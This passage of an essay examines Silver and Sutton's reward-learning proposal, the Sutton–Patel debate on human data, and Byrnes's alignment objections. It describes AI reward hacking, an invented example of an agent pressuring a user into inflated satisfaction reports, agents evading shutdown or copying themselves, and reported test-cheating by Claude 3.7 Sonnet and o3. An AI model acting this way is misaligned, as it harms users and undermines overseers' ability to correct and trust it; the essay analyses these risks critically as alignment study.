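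He also argued from history that, although researchers could in principle start with human knowledge and add methods that scale, this has always turned out badly in practice. They become attached to the human knowledge, he said, and others with more scalable methods overtake them. This restates "The Bitter Lesson" as a warning about how researchers behave.

Patel (2025), in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, answered a week later. He treats imitation and RL as continuous, since predicting a token and being scored on it can be seen as RL with one-token episodes. More importantly, he thinks RL on hard problems worked in 2025 because the models already had a sensible starting point. He compares human data to fossil fuels, which are limited and will eventually be replaced, but which got civilisation to the point where it could build something better. He also notes that the original AlphaGo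 was superhuman even though it began with human games. Human data may stop helping at a large enough scale, but that does not make it harmful.

Patel also agrees with Sutton that LLMs learn nothing lasting while people use them, that they need far more data than a person does, and that systems closer to Sutton's vision will probably replace them eventually. They disagree mainly about how to reach those systems.

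A rough calculation shows why the starting point matters so much in mathematics. Suppose a proof needs ten tactics, and only one of the 1,000 available at each step works. An agent that picks at random completes the proof with probability (1/1,000)¹⁰, or 10⁻³⁰, so in practice it would never find a proof to learn from. If imitating human proofs raises the chance of picking the right tactic to 30%, the probability becomes 0.3¹⁰, or about 1 in 170,000, and a system that makes millions of attempts will succeed many times. AlphaZero did not have this problem because every game ends in a result, however badly both sides play. An agent without human data could start with one-step theorems and work up to longer proofs, but someone or something would have to supply the theorems in the right order.

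Research on provers supports this. *AIProver* cites work in which a model that stalled under RL began to improve after researchers primed it with the right behaviours, and other work in which extra training on suitable data made a model much more responsive to RL. But it also warns that a supervised stage after RL can erode what the model learned, because it changes the model's behaviour more than RL on the model's own attempts does. So human data can help or hurt the same model, depending on whether it is used before or after RL.

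Sutton's point about priors looks weak in mathematics, where Lean can check whether a guess is right. But he had told Patel that mathematics is a special case, closer to planning than to finding out how the world behaves. Someone who agrees with him can accept every proof of 2026 and still doubt that an LLM is a good basis for an agent that has to learn from the physical world. The evidence favours Patel on mathematics, but I don't think it settles much beyond that.

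### Ineffable Intelligence as a test

Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, comes closest to testing the second claim directly. Its stated method is to train agents by RL without pre-training them on human text. In *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*, Adshead (2026) calls the company an "anti-LLM" developer of "superlearners".

Ineffable raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 and was valued at $5 billion by September, according to Kahn. The valuation reflects what investors would pay for a stake in Silver's idea. They now profit if others believe in it too, so neither the valuation nor their praise is evidence that the method works. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* that Ineffable chose Google Cloud as its infrastructure partner in June and will use Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. Suppliers'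 support is not evidence either, since Google earns money from that deal whatever the agents learn.

The team is strong in this kind of research. In September the company named six more "cofounders", with backgrounds at DeepMind, the AI company InstaDeep and the venture firm Flying Fish. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *The Ineffable Intelligence cofounders who did not found it* that none of them founded the company. One of the six is Junhyuk Oh, who worked with Silver on DiscoRL, the system that discovered its own learning rule.

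Ineffable does not appear to have published any results as of early December 2026. If its agents became broadly capable without human text, that would show that such text is unnecessary. To show that the text does harm, they would have to outperform agents that had the same computing power and environments but began with pre-training. A failure would be ambiguous, because the fault might lie in the environments or in too little computation.

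It is also unclear what counts as leaving human data out. People will presumably build many of the simulators and choose many of the rewards. An agent that learns mathematics in Lean with access to Mathlib can use centuries of human definitions and theorems, even if it has never read a sentence of English.

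## Silver's answer on alignment: the health goal and the paperclips

The rules of Go determine who has won, and Lean's kernel checks whether a proof is valid. An assistant has no comparable test of whether it has made someone healthier in the way they hoped. Silver turns to goals of this kind at 35:33. He would like a person to say what they want in ordinary terms, and the system to translate that into numbers it can optimise by itself.

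Fry suggests that if she asks to be healthier this year, the system might use her resting heart rate and body mass index as the reward. Silver agrees, and adds that the combination of measures should change over time. The system might start with resting heart rate, then add a measure of anxiety after the user says that anxiety matters too. He says this way "a very small amount of human data" allows "a vast amount of learning from experience". People would still give judgements, but about the goal rather than each action.

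Fry points out that an agent that minimised resting heart rate would get a perfect score by killing the user, because the lowest possible rate is zero. This is *specification gaming*, or reward hacking, which means scoring well on the reward as written while defeating its purpose. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, explains it with King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and lost his food, water and daughter.

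Silver's answer is more human input. If the user reports feeling uncomfortable, the system should change what it optimises. He applies this to the paperclip thought experiment, which the essay credits to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In it, an AI told to make paperclips covers the world with them. Silver imagines a system whose overall goal is human well-being and that understands signs of distress. Once the paperclips began to upset people, it would switch to optimising a different combination of measures.

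"I don't want to claim that we have the answers," Silver tells Fry, and he expects safety to take an enormous amount of research. But he thinks some version of this approach could be "more adaptive and therefore safer than what we have today".

The paperclip case is easier for Silver's proposal to handle than Fry's example. Paperclips pile up gradually while people can still complain, but a user whose heart has stopped can't give feedback.

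### A reward function that learns from its user

In the essay, Silver and Sutton suggest that the reward function could be a neural network that takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment and outputs a single number. For "improve my fitness" it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps, and for "help me learn Spanish" it might use exam results. The network would then be fine-tuned based on how satisfied the user is.

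They call this *bi-level optimisation* and describe it only in words. One way to write it is:

Inner level: θ*(w) = the θ that maximises E[r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + …], where rₜ = R(xₜ, uₜ; w)

Outer level: w* = the w that maximises E[F] when the agent follows the policy θ*(w)

Here xₜ stands for signals from the environment, such as a step count, and uₜ for what the user says. R is the reward function, and w is its adjustable settings. The policy has parameters θ, F is the satisfaction the user reports, and E is the average over possible outcomes. The inner process trains the agent on the current reward, while the outer process changes that reward so that the trained agent gets higher satisfaction reports. In practice the two would take turns. The agent would train for a while, the user would react, and w would shift a little.

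Silver had worked on this kind of nested learning before, in Meta-Gradient RL, but there the outer process improved scores in Atari games. Here it improves what a person reports, and the agent can influence that person. The user's actual welfare appears in neither line, and F is a proxy for it, much as the step count is a proxy for fitness.

### An invented example with three plans

Suppose a fitness assistant can coach the user honestly, attach the step tracker to a machine that shakes it, or pressure the user into reporting satisfaction. The reward is (1 − w) × steps + w × satisfaction, with steps in thousands per day and satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10. The numbers are invented.

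| Plan | Tracker steps | Reported satisfaction | Real welfare | Reward, w = 0 | Reward, w = 0.65 | Reward, w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest coaching | 12 | 7 | 8 | 12 | **8.75** | 8.0 |
| Shaking the tracker | 20 | 2 | 3 | **20** | 8.3 | 5.6 |
| Pressuring the user | 4 | 10 | 1 | 4 | 7.9 | **8.8** |

At first the reward counts only steps, so the agent shakes the tracker. The user is annoyed and reports a satisfaction score of 2. The outer process then gives satisfaction more weight, and at w = 0.65 honest coaching earns the most reward. So far the correction has worked as Silver hopes.

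But the outer process selects for the highest reported satisfaction. If it also tries w = 0.8, the agent switches to pressuring the user and the reports rise from 7 to 10. The outer process has no other measure, so this counts as an improvement and it doesn't return to the earlier setting, even though that setting was good.

The pressure could be as mild as an assistant nagging the user until they give it a 10 to make it stop. This plan would score worse if the user could report it to someone outside the agent's reach. Such reporting would help, but it is a safeguard added to the feedback, and someone has to keep it working against an agent that gets more reward by evading it.

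Silver's own complaint about human raters also applies at the outer level, because users can't penalise a harm they don't see. Having users report afterwards helps with a bad cake, but much less with harm that takes ten years to appear.

### The essay's case for safety

Silver and Sutton concede that learning from experience will increase some risks. People have fewer chances to step in when agents pursue long-term goals on their own, so such agents require "a high bar of trust and responsibility". Agents that move away from human data and human ways of thinking may also be harder to interpret. Silver and Sutton also suggest three possible benefits.

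One is that an agent that keeps learning could adapt when a pandemic changes society or a piece of hardware fails, whereas a fixed system may go on as before. It could also notice that its behaviour is causing concern or distress, and change it. This is an advantage if the agent already has a reason to care about the distress. But Silver and Sutton also want it to "learn to circumvent malfunctioning hardware", and the same skill could help it get around an off switch.

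They also argue that people can correct a bad reward function by trial and error before paperclip production uses up the Earth's resources. They compare this to the way people set goals for each other and revise them when someone exploits them. The comparison is fair, and they accept that it offers "no guarantee of perfect alignment". Managers often do fix bad targets, partly because their employees are about as capable as they are and can't rewrite the targets themselves.

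The remaining benefit is that real-world testing takes time. Even if AI designs a drug, it still has to be tested in patients, and Silver and Sutton suggest that such delays may naturally slow AI self-improvement. This is plausible for medicine, but the effect is much weaker for work done inside computers. AlphaGo Zero's first millions of games and OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof each took only a few days. AI research consists largely of writing code and running training experiments, and DiscoRL's learning rule came entirely from simulated environments. So the effect is weakest on self-improvement, which Silver and Sutton hope it will slow, although the supply of chips and electricity still sets a limit. The world models the essay proposes would weaken the effect further, since an agent with a good one can predict the results of many actions for each one it takes.

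### Byrnes's objections

*“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2025) is the most detailed reply to these proposals. Steven Byrnes works full-time on how to align RL agents, and he agrees with Silver and Sutton that the most powerful future AI will be an RL agent. But he thinks their reward scheme would produce something like a human sociopath, which cooperates while it benefits from doing so and doesn't care whether its users live or die.

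He begins with specification gaming. An agent rewarded for steps could put the tracker on a paint shaker, and one rewarded for sleep could drug the user. If the goal is to learn Spanish over five years, the agent could steal money to pay for tutors or threaten whoever runs the exam. Adding user feedback to the reward only gives the agent a reason to force the user to give positive feedback.

A commenter on the post replied that ordinary human feedback would deal with these cases. A young agent would be too weak to force anyone to do anything, so its attempts would earn bad ratings and it would learn not to try. Byrnes answered that AlphaZero learns early in its chess training that losing its queen is bad, but still discovers queen sacrifices later, because a good learner keeps exploring. That seems right if coercion eventually earns the agent more reward, as it does in the invented example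 above.

Another commenter is more hopeful, arguing that cheating spoils useful work as well as safety. An agent that games its reward will write papers that only look good and code that doesn't run, so companies would have to solve specification gaming before they could build very capable agents. Byrnes thinks they could get by with a crude fix, a reward button that the owner presses only once the work has clearly succeeded, for example when the money is in the bank. The agent would be profitable until it could seize the button. The commenter objected that waiting for a person to check gives up most of the value of automation. That depends on the task, since people can tell that an umbrella keeps them dry without knowing how to make one. But Byrnes accepts that the button would fail for alignment research, where wrong arguments often convince people.

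Byrnes's next objection is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent learns a goal that matches the reward in training but differs from it in new situations. This can happen because an agent chooses plans with its value function, which may be wrong in situations the agent has not met. His example is a person whose learned values lead them to refuse an addictive drug, even though it would feel good and so activate the brain's reward system. Some people with an addiction take medicine that blocks the pleasure, which amounts to editing their own reward function. We are glad when people do this, but a programmer would not want an agent to edit the reward function they had written.

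Byrnes himself gives the best reply to this in the comments, where he says that misgeneralisation usually corrects itself in an agent that never stops learning, because the agent acts on the mistaken value, gets a poor reward and updates. This is a substantial point in favour of Silver and Sutton's continuous streams of experience. Byrnes makes exceptions for situations the agent deliberately avoids and for actions it can't undo, such as copying itself to another computer. The worst outcomes fall under these exceptions, so his reply makes everyday errors less worrying but offers little reassurance about catastrophe.

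The same distinction matters for Byrnes's objection to correction by trial and error. Developers now train an agent, see what it does, and switch it off and change something if they don't like the result. Byrnes expects this to work well for a long time and then fail abruptly. A capable planner prepares for obstacles, as a person packs lunch if the cafeteria might be closed. Being switched off is an obstacle to almost any plan, so the agent might behave well until developers could no longer switch it off. They would probably see some warning signs earlier, but he fears they would train these away and believe they had solved the problem.

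Another commenter wrote that a thoughtful defender of Silver might say that alignment is a real problem and the essay's sketch is not enough, but that researchers will have time to work on it before any AI can do irreparable damage. Byrnes replied that nobody yet knows whether the problem has a solution. Another suggestion in the comments was to contain untrusted systems, for instance by resetting their memory, and use them to help with alignment research. That might give researchers more time, but resetting an agent's memory cuts off the long stream of experience from which Silver wants it to learn.

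Byrnes's objection to the bi-level scheme is the most basic of these. He imagines a reward function with 100 adjustable weights, one for each measure, and a clever process for choosing them. He argues that the quality of the process doesn't matter if every setting leads a powerful agent to do something dangerous, and he calls the space of settings a "100-dimensional snake pit".

This claim is stronger than the invented example supports, since one range of weights there gives honest coaching. Byrnes would say that a more capable agent would find a fourth plan that beats coaching at those weights too. To support his claim, he asks for any reward function in code and promises to show how an agent could game it. The challenge is persuasive but isn't a proof, and Byrnes doesn't claim the problem is impossible. He thinks a safe reward function probably exists, because human brains learn by RL and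 most people care about others. He suspects that our social instincts reward us partly for what we think, as well as for what we do, and says nobody knows how to write that down.

Rewarding only short-term results might avoid the problem, because an agent that has an hour to improve someone's fitness gains little from stealing money or copying itself. But Byrnes points out that this gives up the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want most. He also notes that other DeepMind researchers, working on a method called MONA, treat effective strategies that people can't understand as a danger to avoid. Silver sees move 37 as such a strategy and as a reason to want more of them.

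Sutton tends to question the worry itself. In a talk that Byrnes quotes, Sutton asks whether AIs are threatening us and says, "They don't even exist yet." Byrnes answers that the essay is full of predictions about agents that don't exist yet, based on reasoning about algorithms, and that one can reason about dangers in the same way. In Shanghai that September, Sutton called such fear overblown and said that some of those who encourage it stand to gain, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025). In 2023 he had argued that it may be desirable, and even necessary, to give advanced agents autonomy one day, as Rifat reports in *What is the future of AI alignment?* Silver's proposal, by contrast, keeps agents subject to people's feedback, so the two co-authors may want somewhat different things from it.

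### Cheating in models trained with RL

Specification gaming was familiar from older RL systems. *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), also by Byrnes, describes a program that paused Tetris forever to avoid losing. By 2025 language models were doing similar things in real programming work. Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes wrote code that handled only the specific cases in a test, so it passed without solving the problem. The company attributed this to reward hacking during RL, in a statement quoted in *Steve Byrnes's Shortform*.

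Byrnes points out that a model receives no reward once customers are using it, so not every such case is a model chasing its reward. He offers two explanations for the lying and cheating that users saw in OpenAI's o3. The model may have cheated successfully in training and kept doing it. Or its training may have been impossible to cheat, but taught it to pursue success so single-mindedly that it cheated later, when it could.

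If models cheat because the tests used in training were faulty, developers can fix the tests, which is the kind of correction Silver has in mind. But better tests won't be enough if training on sound tests can also produce a model that cheats. Anthropic's statement favours the first explanation for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but doesn't establish which explanation applies to o3.

In April 2025 Byrnes expected companies to fix o3's dishonesty very soon and without new ideas, because flagrant lying is easy to spot and penalise. So even a severe critic of Silver's plan thinks feedback works on misbehaviour people can see. He doubts it works on misbehaviour an agent has learned to hide. If visible cheating falls, people can't tell from that alone whether the model has stopped cheating or learned to hide it.

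### Human text as a source of decency

Byrnes (2026) later turned this into an argument about human data in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*. He holds that an AI can achieve impressive things either by imitating people or by searching for whatever actions bring about a result. In his view, LLMs mostly imitate, and since most people aren't ruthless, LLMs aren't either. RL agents search for results, and will lie or manipulate if that works better, unless someone designs a reward that prevents it.

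Byrnes uses guessed numbers in *Foom & Doom 2* to illustrate how much of LLMs' ability comes from imitation. An untrained network might have a 10⁻⁵⁰ chance of producing a particular difficult proof. Training on human text might raise that to 0.1%, human feedback to 1%, and RL with checkable answers to 30%. Measured in orders of magnitude, human text accounts for nearly all of this improvement. Byrnes thinks that LLMs pick up human habits of decency along with the skill, and that RL then weakens those habits somewhat by selecting for success by any means.

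If he is right, the human text that supposedly holds a model near the human level also makes it behave somewhat like a decent person, an effect that Silver's argument about the ceiling leaves out. A commenter suggested that RL could therefore turn an LLM into a capable agent with roughly human goals. Patel similarly argues that human data provides a useful starting point, though for skill rather than values. Byrnes doubts that the values would last, because the longer a system learns from results, the less its original training matters.

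He also wrote in February that LLMs which rely on imitation would never get far beyond their training data. The proofs later that year make that look less certain, though his test is harder than proving new theorems. He asks whether AIs sealed in a box for thousands of years could build up new sciences without help, as humanity did. If RL made the proofs possible, then by his own reasoning the models behind them have already moved some way towards the dangerous kind.

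Silver takes the risk seriously, at least in principle. Byrnes credits him with the view that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The question is now a practical one for his company, Ineffable. Its agents would not be pre-trained on human text, so they would not start with whatever decency LLMs pick up from that text. Any concern they had for people would have to come from their rewards and training environments.
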